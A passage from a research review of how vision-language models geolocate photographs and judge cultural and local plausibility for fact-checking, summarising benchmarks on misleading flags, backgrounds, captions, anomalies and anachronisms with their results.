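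Inserting a person cut the share of guesses within 2,500 km of the true location by 16% to 47%, depending on the system. The share fell from 81.9% to 55.3% for GeoCLIP, a specialised geolocation system, and from 79.3% to 65.3% for Qwen3-VL 8B, a general model.

Some of this loss occurs because the inserted person hides part of the background. To measure that effect, Niccoli and colleagues masked the person's outline in both the edited and the original pictures. They attribute 8.5 points of GeoCLIP's 26.6-point drop to hidden scenery, 0.7 to accidental changes in the background, 8.4 to the face and 9.0 to the rest of the person, including clothes. Guesses also shifted toward the region associated with the person's category. Among the general models, 16% to 24% of guesses that had been outside that region moved into it. Stereotypical clothing reduced accuracy further for most groups, with GeoCLIP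 losing another 15.5 points when the inserted person was Black.

A model that infers location from people's appearance is prone to circular reasoning. It may place a scene in a country because of what people are wearing, then judge that their clothes fit the country. It can also wrongly flag a real photograph as implausible. Given one of a Nigerian family in London, it might place the scene in Lagos and treat the British road markings as the mistake. Such errors would affect migrants, tourists and minorities most. Niccoli and colleagues tested specialised systems and open models, not the leading commercial ones, which may be less influenced by appearance.

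### Can models check a place that the caption names?

Fact-checkers usually start with a claimed place, so they need a model to confirm or reject that place more than to guess a location. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested five models on this task with street-level photographs from 109 sites in 30 cities. Each model received a photograph and the name of a place, and had to judge whether the photographer had stood within 150 metres of it. The false claims named places up to 6 km away.

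A model that always answers "yes" would accept every true claim, so Zhang and Wang use a measure that also counts the false ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of true claims that the model accepts, F is the share of false claims that it accepts, and z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. Always answering "yes" makes H and F equal, which gives a d′ of 0. Accepting 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones gives a d′ of about 1. None of the models, which included Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, reached a d′ of 1 at the 150-metre tolerance. Their stated confidence was at least 0.8 in 83.8% of the cases where they accepted a false claim, so discarding low-confidence answers would not have caught many of these errors.

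Telling one street from the next is much harder than telling Manila from Jakarta, so these results are weak evidence about how models handle captions that only name a country. In a second, more widely relevant experiment, Zhang and Wang told the models "I took this photo near X", where X was in the right area but up to 6 km from where the photo was taken, and asked for the exact location. At sites where the pictures held little evidence, the typical answer was as far from the true location as X was. Across all sites, Qwen3-VL 8B named X in 42.3% of its answers, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 19.2%. Warning the models that the user might be mistaken improved accuracy only where the picture held enough evidence.

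A nearby hint made four of the five models more accurate, so context can sometimes help. But someone who wants an independent test of a caption should ask the model for the location before showing it the caption.

### Journalists' tests

In 2023, Bellingcat, an investigative group known for geolocating images, found that neither Bing's nor Google's chatbot could reliably tell where an image was taken. In June 2025 it tested 20 models on 25 of its own travel photographs and compared them with Google Lens, a reverse image search tool. A few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Lens, and all the other models tested did worse, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025).

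Two months later, Bellingcat dropped five photographs that it had since published and extended the test to 24 models. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* ranks Google's AI Mode first and GPT-5 below o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model. For one city street, o4-mini-high named the street, while GPT-5 Thinking named the wrong country. Another photograph showed a beach hotel and a Ferris wheel in Noordwijk, the Netherlands. Most older models got the country right but not the town, and many answered Scheveningen, a Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel on its pier. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro placed the scene in France. Only AI Mode identified Noordwijk. Most of the 24 models gave a made-up answer at some point.

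All of these models are now more than a year old, but the test still shows that a new version can be worse than the one it replaces. Chatbots can fail even in places that people photograph often, such as the Dutch beach, but twenty photographs spread over every continent are too few to show whether they do worse in places that people seldom photograph.

### The right country is not local knowledge

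Models are less accurate when they have to name a more specific location. The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open source AI geolocation to near parity* reports that GeoVista, an open geolocation model, identified the correct country 92.6% of the time, the correct province 79.6% and the correct city 72.7%. In the Street View experiment, Gemini 3.0 Flash's accuracy also fell by about 20 points between country and city, while the other five models' accuracy fell by 35 to 47 points.

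A model can locate a scene correctly without knowing what belongs there. One or two distinctive clues, such as the name on a shop sign, may be enough to locate a picture, but spotting what is out of place requires knowing the normal range for everything else in view. For example, a model could use a shop sign to place a street in the right district of Dhaka without knowing what colour the buses should be.

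*Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. The study used models that assign probabilities to a list of labels instead of writing text. One model had to choose the right label for an everyday photograph from 100 options. It was right 62.0% of the time when it saw the picture and 5.4% when it saw only the coordinates. Coordinates alone are a weak guide to what someone will photograph, and even a system trained for the task scored only 12.1%. Adding the coordinates to the picture was a more informative test, and it raised the model's score by only 0.6 points. These results probably understate the models' local knowledge, because the models may know more about places by name than by latitude and longitude.

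Location is far more useful to a system that has learned what occurs where. Wongso and colleagues describe a way to combine the two kinds of evidence:

p(y | I, l) ∝ f(y | I) · g(y | l),

where f is the probability of label y given the image I, and g is the probability of finding y at location l. On one set of species photographs, a specialised system that used location in this way improved from 60.2% to 73.5%. Researchers can estimate g for plants and animals because they have large collections of sightings with coordinates. A plausibility check needs the equivalent for bus colours, school uniforms and street signs, which a general model has to pick up from whatever pictures and text it happened to see in training.

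Some details require a more precise location than others. The Philippine police are a national force, so knowing the country is enough to choose the right patch for comparison. Checking a bus or a municipal street sign requires knowing the city, and the models guess cities much less reliably than countries.

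## Do models name what they see or what the surroundings suggest?

Landmarks and people can mislead a model about where a picture was taken. Conversely, once a scene points to a country, a model may name the objects in it to match. Suppose a street is plainly in Manila and one officer wears an Indonesian police patch. A model checking the scene has to identify the patch from its design and then notice that it conflicts with the street. A model that relies on the street will call the patch Philippine and miss the conflict.

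Relying on context is often sensible. Suppose the blurred design fits an Indonesian patch three times as well as a Philippine one, but Philippine patches are 100 times as common on Manila streets. The combined odds are

(100 / 1) × (1 / 3) ≈ 33

to 1 in favour of a Philippine patch, and a model that gives this answer will nearly always be right. The trouble is that a plausibility check is about the rare exceptions. The checker needs to know what the patch looks like before the street influences the answer. The same habit could make a model take an altered flag for the usual one, or read a misspelt sign as if the spelling were correct.

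### Flags and landmarks from the wrong country

Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, measured how much misleading surroundings change a model's answers. Their benchmark, ConfusedTourist, starts with pictures of 243 cultural items from 57 countries: 181 dishes, 38 garments and 24 musical instruments. They paired each item with similar and dissimilar items from other countries, judging similarity by the distance between the countries or by the items' written descriptions. Indonesian *lemper* (rice wrapped in a leaf), for example, is close to Japanese sushi by description.

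They then added the other country's flag, one of its landmarks, or both. In the pasted version, they put the flag in the top right corner and the landmark in the bottom left, each no more than a fifth of the picture's width and height. In the generated version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image redrew the item in the other country, with the flag or landmark in the scene. The item had to stay in the centre and fill at least a third of the picture.

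Irawan and colleagues tested 14 model settings, eight with GPT, Gemini and Claude models and six with open models. The models had to give an item's original name and country of origin, so the right answer stayed the same whatever the background. Pasted cues lowered accuracy by 8.43 points on average and generated cues by 17.34. Flags lowered accuracy more than landmarks did, by up to 18.4 points when pasted, compared with up to 6.9 for pasted landmarks.

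The table shows the percentage of correct country answers in five of the settings when the flag came from the farthest or the nearest country.

| Model | No added cue | Pasted flag, farthest | Pasted flag, nearest | Generated flag, farthest | Generated flag, nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 66.7 | 64.5 | 49.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 63.4 | 51.7 | 35.1 | 37.9 | 27.0 |
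| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 63.5 | 34.1 | 43.6 | 24.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | 37.1 | 31.4 | 26.1 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 44.9 | 10.4 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 5.7 |

A neighbouring country's flag misled models more than a distant country's, probably because neighbours often have similar food and clothes. This is a problem for anyone checking whether an Indonesian scene has been passed off as Philippine.

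Irawan and colleagues conclude that reasoning modes brought no significant benefit, though their figures for GPT-5 look somewhat better. With the nearest country's flag pasted in, GPT-5 lost 28 points with minimal reasoning and 17 with high reasoning. But Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 31 points even with its largest reasoning budget, so extra reasoning doesn't reliably fix the problem.

The misleading cue may not explain all of the larger drop with generated pictures. Redrawing can also change the item itself, and the comparison is with the original pictures, not with redrawn ones with a neutral background. The authors rated a sample of 130 generated images at 4.49 out of 5 for realism, but a dish can look realistic and still lack the detail that identifies it.

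### How often do wrong answers follow the planted cue?

A drop in accuracy doesn't show why the model failed. Irawan and colleagues therefore also measured

D = P(planted country | wrong answer),

the share of wrong country answers that name the country of the added flag or landmark. If a model gets 40 of 100 pictures wrong and names the planted country in 30 of those, D is 75%.

This measure is hard to interpret for neighbouring countries, because a model might mistake Malaysian *songket* cloth for Indonesian batik even without a flag in the picture. A flag from the farthest country gives a cleaner test, since a model has little other reason to name that country. With that flag pasted in, D was 33% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 57% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 94% for Qwen3-VL 8B. Qwen3-VL was wrong about nine times in ten, so about 84% of all its answers named the flag's country.

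When the cue was a landmark from the farthest country, GPT-5 with high reasoning made mistakes on 33.6% of the pasted pictures and 46.9% of the generated ones. By my calculation, only about a third of the extra mistakes named the landmark's country, so something else about the generated pictures was also making the items harder to place.

Across models and regions, lower accuracy went with a higher D (a correlation of −0.76). We would expect this from the odds calculation, because when a model gets little information from the object, the setting determines its answer. Reliance on context should therefore do the most harm where local knowledge is weakest. GPT-5's accuracy did fall more for several regions with little training data, including Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, though it fell relatively little for South-East Asia.

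Irawan and colleagues also examined the attention weights of Qwen3-VL 30B, which set how much each part of the input contributes as the model processes the rest. In a picture of adobo, a stew, with a Brazilian flag, the flag received much more weight than the food. A few words in the prompt, including the geographical ones, accounted for much of the weight on the image. When the researchers removed such words and told the model to judge the object itself, the weights often shifted back to the object and some answers improved, but a correct answer about one garment became wrong.

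This evidence is suggestive at best. The new prompt both removed words and added an instruction, so we can't tell which change mattered, and a large attention weight doesn't prove that the flag caused the answer. If the finding holds, checkers face a trade-off. Locatelli and colleagues found that asking about location can preserve geographical information inside some models, but it may also increase the influence of a misleading flag.

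### The same dish in different places

*World in a Frame* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces a second benchmark, CultureMix, which separates the effect of a background from that of a nearby object. The researchers took 247 pictures of food from 30 countries and replaced the backgrounds with plain white. They then placed the dishes beside other dishes, in front of streets and landmarks from five continents, or both. This produced about 23,000 images, which people checked. Ten models had to name each dish and the country most closely associated with it.

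Adding a second dish to the image barely affected accuracy, but adding a background lowered accuracy at naming the country by 14 points. With a background, models kept only 20% to 40% of the country answers they had given for the dish on plain white. With a second dish, they kept 40% to 80%. Far more answers changed than the drop in accuracy accounts for, so many must have changed from one wrong country to another.

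Across all the mixed pictures, 15% of answers switched to the country of the added food or background, and another 12% to a different country on the same continent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than GPT-5 but more easily swayed. To check whether clutter alone was responsible, Kim and colleagues also tested Gemini with an apple, a car, scissors and a teddy bear. Cultural additions generally did at least as much harm as these objects and made the answers less consistent.

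In this test, backgrounds from other continents did the most harm, and those from the dish's own country helped. ConfusedTourist found the opposite effect of distance, with nearby flags doing more harm than faraway ones. This may be because a street usually suggests a region, so a street from the right region still leaves the right country as an option, while a flag identifies a single country, and a neighbour's flag suggests a believable wrong answer.

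Training on mixed scenes helped, but from a very low base. Kim and colleagues trained two open models on about 5,000 of the images and tested them on dishes from outside the training set. With a background present, accuracy rose from 5.7% to 8.6% for Ovis2.5 9B and from 2.1% to 4.2% for InternVL3 8B. The models' answers became more consistent too. They measured this with entropy,

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

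where p(c) is the share of answers for a dish that name country c. H is zero if the model always names the same country, and it fell from 3.34 to 2.52 for Ovis2.5. However, neither model had reached even 14% accuracy on plain pictures of the test dishes. Training can make a model less dependent on the background without teaching it what the food is.

Telling the models to ignore the surroundings brought smaller gains with backgrounds, of 0.4 to 0.5 points. Asking them to reason step by step made their answers less consistent, and the researchers found that the reasoning often increased the influence of background cues.

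### The expected statement and the true one

Both benchmarks put conflicting cues into a picture. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the model an unaltered picture and a false statement that suits the culture. Its 9,990 images cover 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and each comes with one true statement and two false ones. For a picture of a *khanjar*, a traditional dagger, the false statements are that it is a ceremonial sword for dances and that it is a hunting knife.

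The model judges each statement separately. Mousi and colleagues then calculate how often a model that accepts the true statement also accepts a false one:

CFHR = [Acc(true) − Acc(all three)] / Acc(true).

When tested in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, Google's Gemma 3 27B accepted the true statement for 93 of every 100 pictures, but for about 28 of those it also accepted a false one, giving a CFHR of 0.30. In English its CFHR was 0.19. AIN, a model with extra training on Arabic language and culture, had a CFHR of 0.79 in dialect. It accepted nearly every true statement there, but only because it agreed with most statements of any kind.

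Several models did worse when they reasoned before answering. In one example, Qwen3-VL 32B was given the statement that star anise is common in Middle Eastern cooking and visible in a picture of biryani. It accepted the statement when it answered first. When it reasoned first, it recognised the star anise but rejected the statement on the grounds that the spice is more typical of South and East Asia. Mousi and colleagues count this as a mistake because the spice is visible. But the model objected to the claim about Middle Eastern cooking, so this is a weak example of reasoning overriding sight. A plausibility check needs separate answers on whether an item is visible and whether it is typical of the region.

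In ImageEval 2026, a competition on Arabic images, each team's system received an image and three statements and had to find the one that the image supports. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (Pasa, Najjar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems labelled all three statements correctly for 97.1% of the 1,000 test images in English and 96.4% in Modern Standard Arabic. These results show that systems can often distinguish what is visible from what is merely expected.

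The format made the task easier than a real check, though. Teams knew that exactly one statement was true, so their systems could compare the options, while a journalist checking a suspicious picture has no list guaranteed to contain the right description. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, Hoque and Hossain (2026) report that a small model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, failed on 25.7% of development images when it judged each statement alone and on 14.2% when it saw all three together. Answering before explaining lowered the failure rate further, to 8.2%. A model could also get some of the competition's images right by relying on stereotypes, because the expected statement was the true one.

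The language of the statements mattered most for weaker models. In *NYUAD at ImageEval Shared Tasks* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 97.2% in English and 96.4% in Arabic, while Gemma 4 12B dropped from 92.0% to 81.6%.

Many of the remaining mistakes were about what people were doing. When Hoque and Hossain sorted their best system's 35 errors, the largest group involved the purpose of an object or event. Pasa and colleagues' system mistook a picture of soldiers gathered around a wounded person for combat in both languages. Such mistakes matter in news pictures, where a rescue and an attack can involve the same uniforms and weapons.

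### How much of the remaining error is visual?

Most of these results come from models that newer ones now outperform. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests more recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions don't test local knowledge, so they help show whether the newest models see images accurately enough to use their knowledge.

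The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also wrote each question in four versions and measured how often a model would get all four right four times in a row. By this stricter standard, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on text questions but only 64% to 89% on questions with images.

Visual errors accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The most common were misjudged positions or directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). In 16% of the failures, the model misread something partly hidden or overlapping, as badges and signs often are. More reasoning made the models more reliable overall, but helped far less with vision than with text and symbolic tasks. On the strict standard, raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high added 42.4 points in mathematics and 3.1 in vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate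 set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

The 73% figure isn't a general error rate for vision, because about 58% of the questions include an image and the researchers chose questions that had already caused at least one model to fail. An AI model assigned the causes, although a second one arrived at almost the same share.

In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed what had changed, or accepted a false premise. These errors are closer to relying on expectation. They appear much rarer than errors of vision, but the two are hard to tell apart from an answer alone. If a model reports the usual number of stripes on an altered badge, it may have miscounted or given the number that such badges normally have. Some errors labelled as visual could therefore come from expectation.

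### Are real mixed scenes like the test pictures?

A flag pasted into the corner of a photograph looks artificial, but social media posts often have similar additions. The Philippine police clip, for example, had an emoji and a text box over the footage. If a poster adds a flag to a clip, a model may treat the poster's claim as part of the scene. Checkers can avoid this by cropping out the additions or finding an earlier copy.

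The generated pictures are less like ordinary streets. Each has one large item in the centre, no people, and a flag or landmark chosen to conflict with the item. In a diaspora district, several cues often match each other but not the city. A Filipino restaurant in Dubai may have a Philippine flag above a counter of Philippine food, while the road signs outside are in Arabic and English. A model that follows the flag will get the food right and may get the city wrong. ConfusedTourist measures the opposite mistake, where a model follows the flag and gets the item wrong, so we can't use its scores to predict how models would handle this street.

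Tourist sites come closer to the test, because hotels fly foreign flags and souvenir stalls sell goods from elsewhere. In borderlands, people on both sides may eat the same dish or wear the same cloth, so asking for a single country of origin can be misleading. Irawan and colleagues accept alternative answers for some items, but a model that does not settle on one of two neighbouring countries may be describing the region accurately. For judging plausibility, it is more useful to know whether an item is normal in a place than which country it came from.

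Kim and colleagues collected 100 real photographs of tables with several dishes, half of them mixing cuisines, and cropped out 219 individual dishes for comparison. Models did best when the neighbouring food came from the same culture, less well on the cropped dishes, and worst when the neighbouring food came from another culture. This is some evidence that the effect of context is not limited to generated images. But the test covered only neighbouring food, which had harmed performance far less than backgrounds had in the generated pictures.

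The result also suggests a practical check, which is to ask the model to identify a badge, sign or garment first from a crop and then in the whole scene. If the two answers differ, the surroundings may have influenced the second one. The crop won't always give the better answer, since an authentic setting can help a model recognise an unfamiliar object, and a cropped badge may be too blurred to identify.

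## Do models notice details that do not belong?

In many of the tests described so far, the question identifies what the model should look at, such as a dish to name or a garment to match to a country. Someone checking a clip for the first time doesn't know which detail to ask about. They can only ask whether the scene looks right, so the model has to notice an incorrect shoulder patch among everything else in the frame.

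Researchers have tested whether models notice out-of-place details since at least 2023, mostly with oddities that anyone could spot. A few newer studies use details whose plausibility depends on the place or period, but each tests only part of the ability to judge whether a scene is plausible.

### Pictures made to look odd

*Breaking Common Sense* (Bitton-Guetta, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) introduced WHOOPS!, an early test with 500 generated pictures that defy common sense. The researchers asked 30 designers to think of two things that usually go together and replace one of them. For example, Einstein holding a notebook became Einstein holding a smartphone. Each picture took about 25 attempts, because the intended oddity had to be clear and the picture could contain no others.

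For 100 of the pictures, the designers also made a normal version. Models had to label each picture odd or normal, so guessing would score 50%. The best model that looked at the pictures directly reached 73% after training on similar examples, while people reached 92%. Models found it harder to explain the oddity. Judges accepted 27% of that model's explanations, compared with 95% of people's. GPT-3, a text model working from another model's caption, scored 33%, which rose to 68% when it was given a correct caption. More than half of its gap with people therefore came from poor captions.

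Newer models have long overtaken these, but the way the team chose the pictures is a more lasting problem. Designers showed each picture to three people and reworked it if the oddity wasn't clear to them. This removes mistakes that only a local would notice. A wrong Philippine police patch would have failed this screening unless all three people knew the genuine one.

WEIRD, a successor to WHOOPS!, has a similar limit. *Through the Looking Glass* (2025) describes it as four times the size of WHOOPS!, and *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025) uses it as a basic test of plausibility. Typical violations include children driving cars and guests serving food to waiters. GPT-4o proposed the new kinds of violation, so the test includes some that a model could already generate.

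### Real photographs

*CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) uses 361 real photographs and screenshots from Reddit forums devoted to confusing, irritating or unsafe sights. Of these images, 309 contain a total of 334 anomalies, and the other 52 are normal. Five crowd workers described each image, and expert annotators then merged their descriptions. Models had to describe any anomalies without a list of options to choose from.

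The table gives results for five of the eight models. The first two columns are F1 scores for finding anomalies, first with a plain prompt and then with the best of six prompts. The last column is the percentage of anomalies that the model explained correctly after the researchers told it what the anomaly was.

| Model | Finds, plain prompt | Finds, best prompt | Explains when told |
|---|---|---|---|
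| GPT-4o | 51.2 | 56.6 | 88.0 |
| o1 | 46.0 | 52.8 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.3 | 51.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 35.7 | 35.7 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 24.9 | 38.6 | 85.2 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o found half of the anomalies in the real photographs, and about half of the problems it reported were on the annotators' list. With the same prompt, it had an F1 score of 85.3 on WHOOPS!, which uses artificial pictures. Real photographs are more cluttered, and their anomalies are often subtler. Artificial pictures can also contain visual flaws that make the anomalies easier to find. On another set, in which researchers had inserted objects into ordinary photographs, GPT-4o found 91% of the insertions, but some of the edits had left objects such as half an elephant, which a model can flag without knowing whether elephants belong in the scene.

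Models were best at noticing odd text and things that shouldn't be there. They were much worse at noticing missing things or an item that broke a pattern. GPT-4o did best on anomalies that people had rated as surprising and easy to spot. A local mistake, such as a wrong patch, is often neither, because it still looks like an ordinary patch.

Models raised false alarms when they misperceived an image or misjudged what it showed. GPT-4o reported a missing chair at a table where every place had one, and Qwen2.5-VL flagged a star beside a lift button as an anomaly, although a star commonly marks the ground floor. About half of GPT-4o's false alarms were errors of reasoning or knowledge, like Qwen2.5-VL's. Asking a model three times and keeping only the anomalies that appeared in at least two answers cut false alarms from 191 to 142 per model on average. Anyone using a chatbot to check pictures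 can easily do the same, although it won't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Knowing and noticing

All eight models could explain at least 80% of the anomalies once someone had pointed them out. GPT-4o explained 90.9% of the anomalies it had found on its own and 85.2% of those it had missed. If a lack of knowledge had caused most of the misses, the second figure should have been far lower. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that models often have the knowledge but fail to use it when they look at a picture.

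The explanation task, however, tells models what the anomaly is. Anyone told that a bowl of soup came with a fork and no spoon can explain the problem without seeing the picture. The researchers also didn't ask models to explain invented anomalies, so we don't know how readily the models would have justified those.

Another experiment suggests that a good explanation doesn't require a good view of the anomaly. The researchers told GPT-4o what was wrong and asked it to draw a box around it. They scored the overlap between its box A and the correct box B as

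IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B),

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Only 21.7% of the boxes reached even 0.10. Part of this may be a weakness at giving coordinates, which earlier studies had also found.

When a model misses an everyday anomaly, it probably failed to notice the detail, since the knowledge needed is mostly common in training data. If it misses a mistake in a Philippine police patch, it may have failed to notice the detail or may lack the knowledge to recognize it as wrong. A follow-up question about the patch can help show which, but it also tells the model where to look, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model would have caught the mistake alone.

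### Whose idea of normal?

What counts as an anomaly depends on what people expect, which varies between countries. The crowd workers who first labelled the CAVE pictures all had to be in the United States, although the wider team of annotators came from four continents. Bhagwatkar and colleagues therefore looked for anomalies that would be normal elsewhere. They examined the 35 anomalies whose ratings varied most between annotators and judged that four, all of which GPT-4o had flagged, reflected Western norms.

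This is what we'd expect from a model with Western assumptions, but four cases are too few to show that GPT-4o has them. GPT-4o found about half of all the anomalies, and at that rate it would flag all four of these about one time in 16. Four out of four is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 100%. There was also no comparison group of scenes that are normal in the West but odd elsewhere. A model without a Western bias should flag those scenes less often in Western settings than in others.

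More than four of the anomalies may depend on culture. To check for others, the researchers asked GPT-4o which anomalies did, and it picked out the same four. But if GPT-4o shares the annotators' assumptions, it may have overlooked the same cases they did.

In the same check, GPT-4o flagged the four scenes when the researchers asked what was anomalous, but recognised them as culturally specific when they asked about culture. A second question, such as "would this be normal where the picture was taken?", might therefore remove some false alarms. The evidence is thin, because the researchers had developed the culture question on a small sample that included the same four scenes.

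### Are two cultures in one picture a mistake?

*Culture in a Frame* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives models a task that sounds close to checking local plausibility. Its benchmark, C³B, includes 1,023 generated comic pages, each showing objects from one or more cultures. Models first identify the background culture and the cultural objects. They then say whether the page contains a cultural conflict and, if so, which objects conflict with the background.

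SPHINX, the best of 11 open models, correctly judged whether there was a conflict 69.2% of the time. None of the models correctly identified what the conflict was more than 3.9% of the time. Three graduate students, tested on 300 questions, always detected the conflict correctly. They identified it correctly on 60% of the easy pages, which showed one culture, and on 35% of the hardest, which showed four or five.

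The gap between detecting a conflict and naming it has simpler possible explanations than models noticing a problem without understanding it. Detection is a yes-or-no question, so a model that always answered "yes" could score well if most pages contained a conflict. Naming the conflict depends on the model's earlier answers about the background and the objects, so one early mistake can spoil the final answer. Some models failed for more basic reasons, as LLaVA-NeXT kept answering "nothing" and LLaVA-1.5 didn't follow the instructions. Two other models have identical scores on the first three questions, which is another reason for caution.

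The larger problem is that Song and colleagues count any page that depicts two distinct cultures as a conflict. They clarify that they mean "co-occurrence conflict" rather than hostility, but such co-occurrence is ordinary. Under their definition, a Filipino restaurant in Dubai is a conflict, and so is a Japanese car outside a Moroccan mosque if the car counts as a cultural object. Kim and colleagues instead start from the observation that cultural elements of diverse origins often appear in the same scene.

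The students' perfect score therefore shows that people can apply the rule, but it doesn't show that the scenes are implausible. A model that learned the rule would wrongly flag scenes from port cities, border towns, tourist districts and migrant neighbourhoods. It would also miss the errors that matter most to a fact-checker, such as an outdated police badge in a picture where everything comes from one culture. A plausibility test has to be based on whether the details would occur together at that place and time.

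### Behaviour that breaks a local norm

NormViz, the set of image pairs that differ in one culturally relevant detail, uses a better standard. People from each country decided whether the behaviour was valued, offensive or neutral there. Yerukola and colleagues recruited 212 annotators, and only 38.6% of the 8,456 candidate pairs passed the checks on image quality, agreement and whether both images concerned the same norm.

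Most models' weak scores on offensive behaviour are partly a matter of arithmetic, because a rare label is harder to score well on. About 18% of the images show offensive behaviour. A model guessing among the three labels would catch a third of those images, and 18% of its "offensive" labels would be right, which gives an F1 score of

2 × 0.18 × 0.33 / (0.18 + 0.33) ≈ 0.23,

or 23 out of 100. For valued behaviour, guessing would score about 36.

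On offensive behaviour, Gemini 3 Flash scored 53.8, far above guessing, while GPT-5.2 (17.9) and Qwen2.5-VL 7B (13.8) scored below it. The two low-scoring models probably used the label very rarely. They may fail to recognise the offence, or they may tend to avoid calling anyone's behaviour offensive. That tendency might not extend to badges and signs, where calling something wrong insults nobody.

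The type of picture mattered too. The three models that the researchers examined most closely did worse on pairs made by editing one detail of an existing image than on pairs of separately generated images, presumably because the difference was smaller. But two Qwen3-VL models, before extra training, did slightly better on the edited pairs. All five models did worst on real photographs, which made up only a small part of the test but are the closest to what fact-checkers see.

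Written descriptions helped the models more when the pictures were removed. GPT-5.2 labelled both images correctly in 37.8% of pairs when given the pictures and descriptions, and in 45.3% when given only the descriptions. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 32.7% and 40.8%. Yerukola and colleagues suggest that models struggle to connect images of cultural behaviour with the words for it, so the picture adds noise.

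The descriptions also make the relevant detail easier to notice. One reads "a pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice", while the picture also shows a table, a room and other people, any of which could draw the model's attention away. As in CAVE, models do much better when someone has already singled out the relevant detail. Even with the descriptions, GPT-5.2 failed on more than half of the pairs, so a lack of knowledge remains a large part of the problem for local norms.

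### Objects from the wrong period

A detail can fit the country but not the period. *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Ranjan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on pictures of 1,600 Indian objects, from prehistoric pottery to modern works, without catalogue text. The table shows percentage accuracy for two of the models on the six types of question.

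| Question | Guessing | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which materials did not yet exist? | 6.25 | 85.3 | 92.1 |
| Which period is this object from? | 25.0 | 60.3 | 65.0 |
| Which of four objects is from another period? | 25.0 | 45.3 | 57.1 |
| Which techniques were available? | 6.25 | 49.8 | 56.0 |
| Which three of five objects share a period? | 10.0 | 32.3 | 45.2 |
| What is the order of these four objects? | 4.2 | 30.7 | 37.2 |

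GPT-5.2 had the best overall score, 58.7%. The question about the object from another period comes closest to testing whether a model notices what doesn't belong, and GPT-5.2 got it wrong more than 40% of the time. It did far better on the question about materials, but that question may not require dating the object precisely. Someone who knows that synthetic dyes are modern can rule them out for both a medieval object and a Bronze Age one.

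The errors suggest that models often dated objects by appearance. They tended to treat weathered objects as older, and GPT-5.2 placed a well-preserved Bronze Age seal after a worn sculpture made many centuries later. When asked which objects shared a period, models often grouped those made of the same material, such as terracotta. When they assigned an object to the wrong period, they were off by only one period 68% of the time.

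That last result is discouraging for news pictures. Most of the periods in this test last for centuries, while a police force can change its uniform overnight. But recent details may be easier to date because more dated photographs of them exist. The study also has no matching set of European objects, so it can't show whether models are worse at dating Indian ones.

Plausibility depends on whether details agree with one another, and in *Pothen* (Jiang, Kabir and colleagues, 2026), models' answers about the same object often didn't. The study showed nine models 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty and asked for each one's title, culture, period, origin and creator. The models' average scores across these fields ranged from 36% to 50%, but they got all five right for only 2% to 8% of objects. For comparison, a model with an independent 50% chance on each field would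 get all five right 3% of the time. When a model named the right creator, at least one other field was wrong 84% of the time.

### Fires mistaken for festivals

A model can also miss that a scene is abnormal because the question assumes it is normal. *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures* (Yu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 77 pictures of fire: 30 of Western festivals, 37 of non-Western festivals and 10 of emergencies such as wildfires. The prompt was always "Please identify the cultural event or tradition shown in this image." Several models mistook an emergency for a festival. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, identified one emergency as Las Fallas, a Spanish festival at which people burn large figures.

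Such a mistake could be dangerous, but it was uncommon here. Each model got 70% to 100% of the emergencies right, with at most three pictures wrong, and about 10 of the 90 answers across all nine models were wrong. The researchers describe the prompt as a deliberate stress test, and they didn't compare it with a neutral question such as "what is happening here?". The study therefore shows that a leading question can produce this error, but not how often it would happen without one.

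Yu and colleagues also argue that models recognise Western festivals and fail on others, but their results only partly support this. Every model scored zero on Huobajie, the torch festival of China's Yi people, and between 60% and 100% on Burning Man in the United States. But no model scored above 10% on Samhuinn, a Scottish fire festival, while the best score on Peru's Inti Raymi was 43%. How widely people photograph and write about a festival may matter more than whether it is Western. The study has too few pictures of most festivals to settle this. Its examples also contain contradictions, such as one that shows GPT-4o correctly naming Huobajie, although the results give it no correct answers for that festival.

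### Models as judges of local detail

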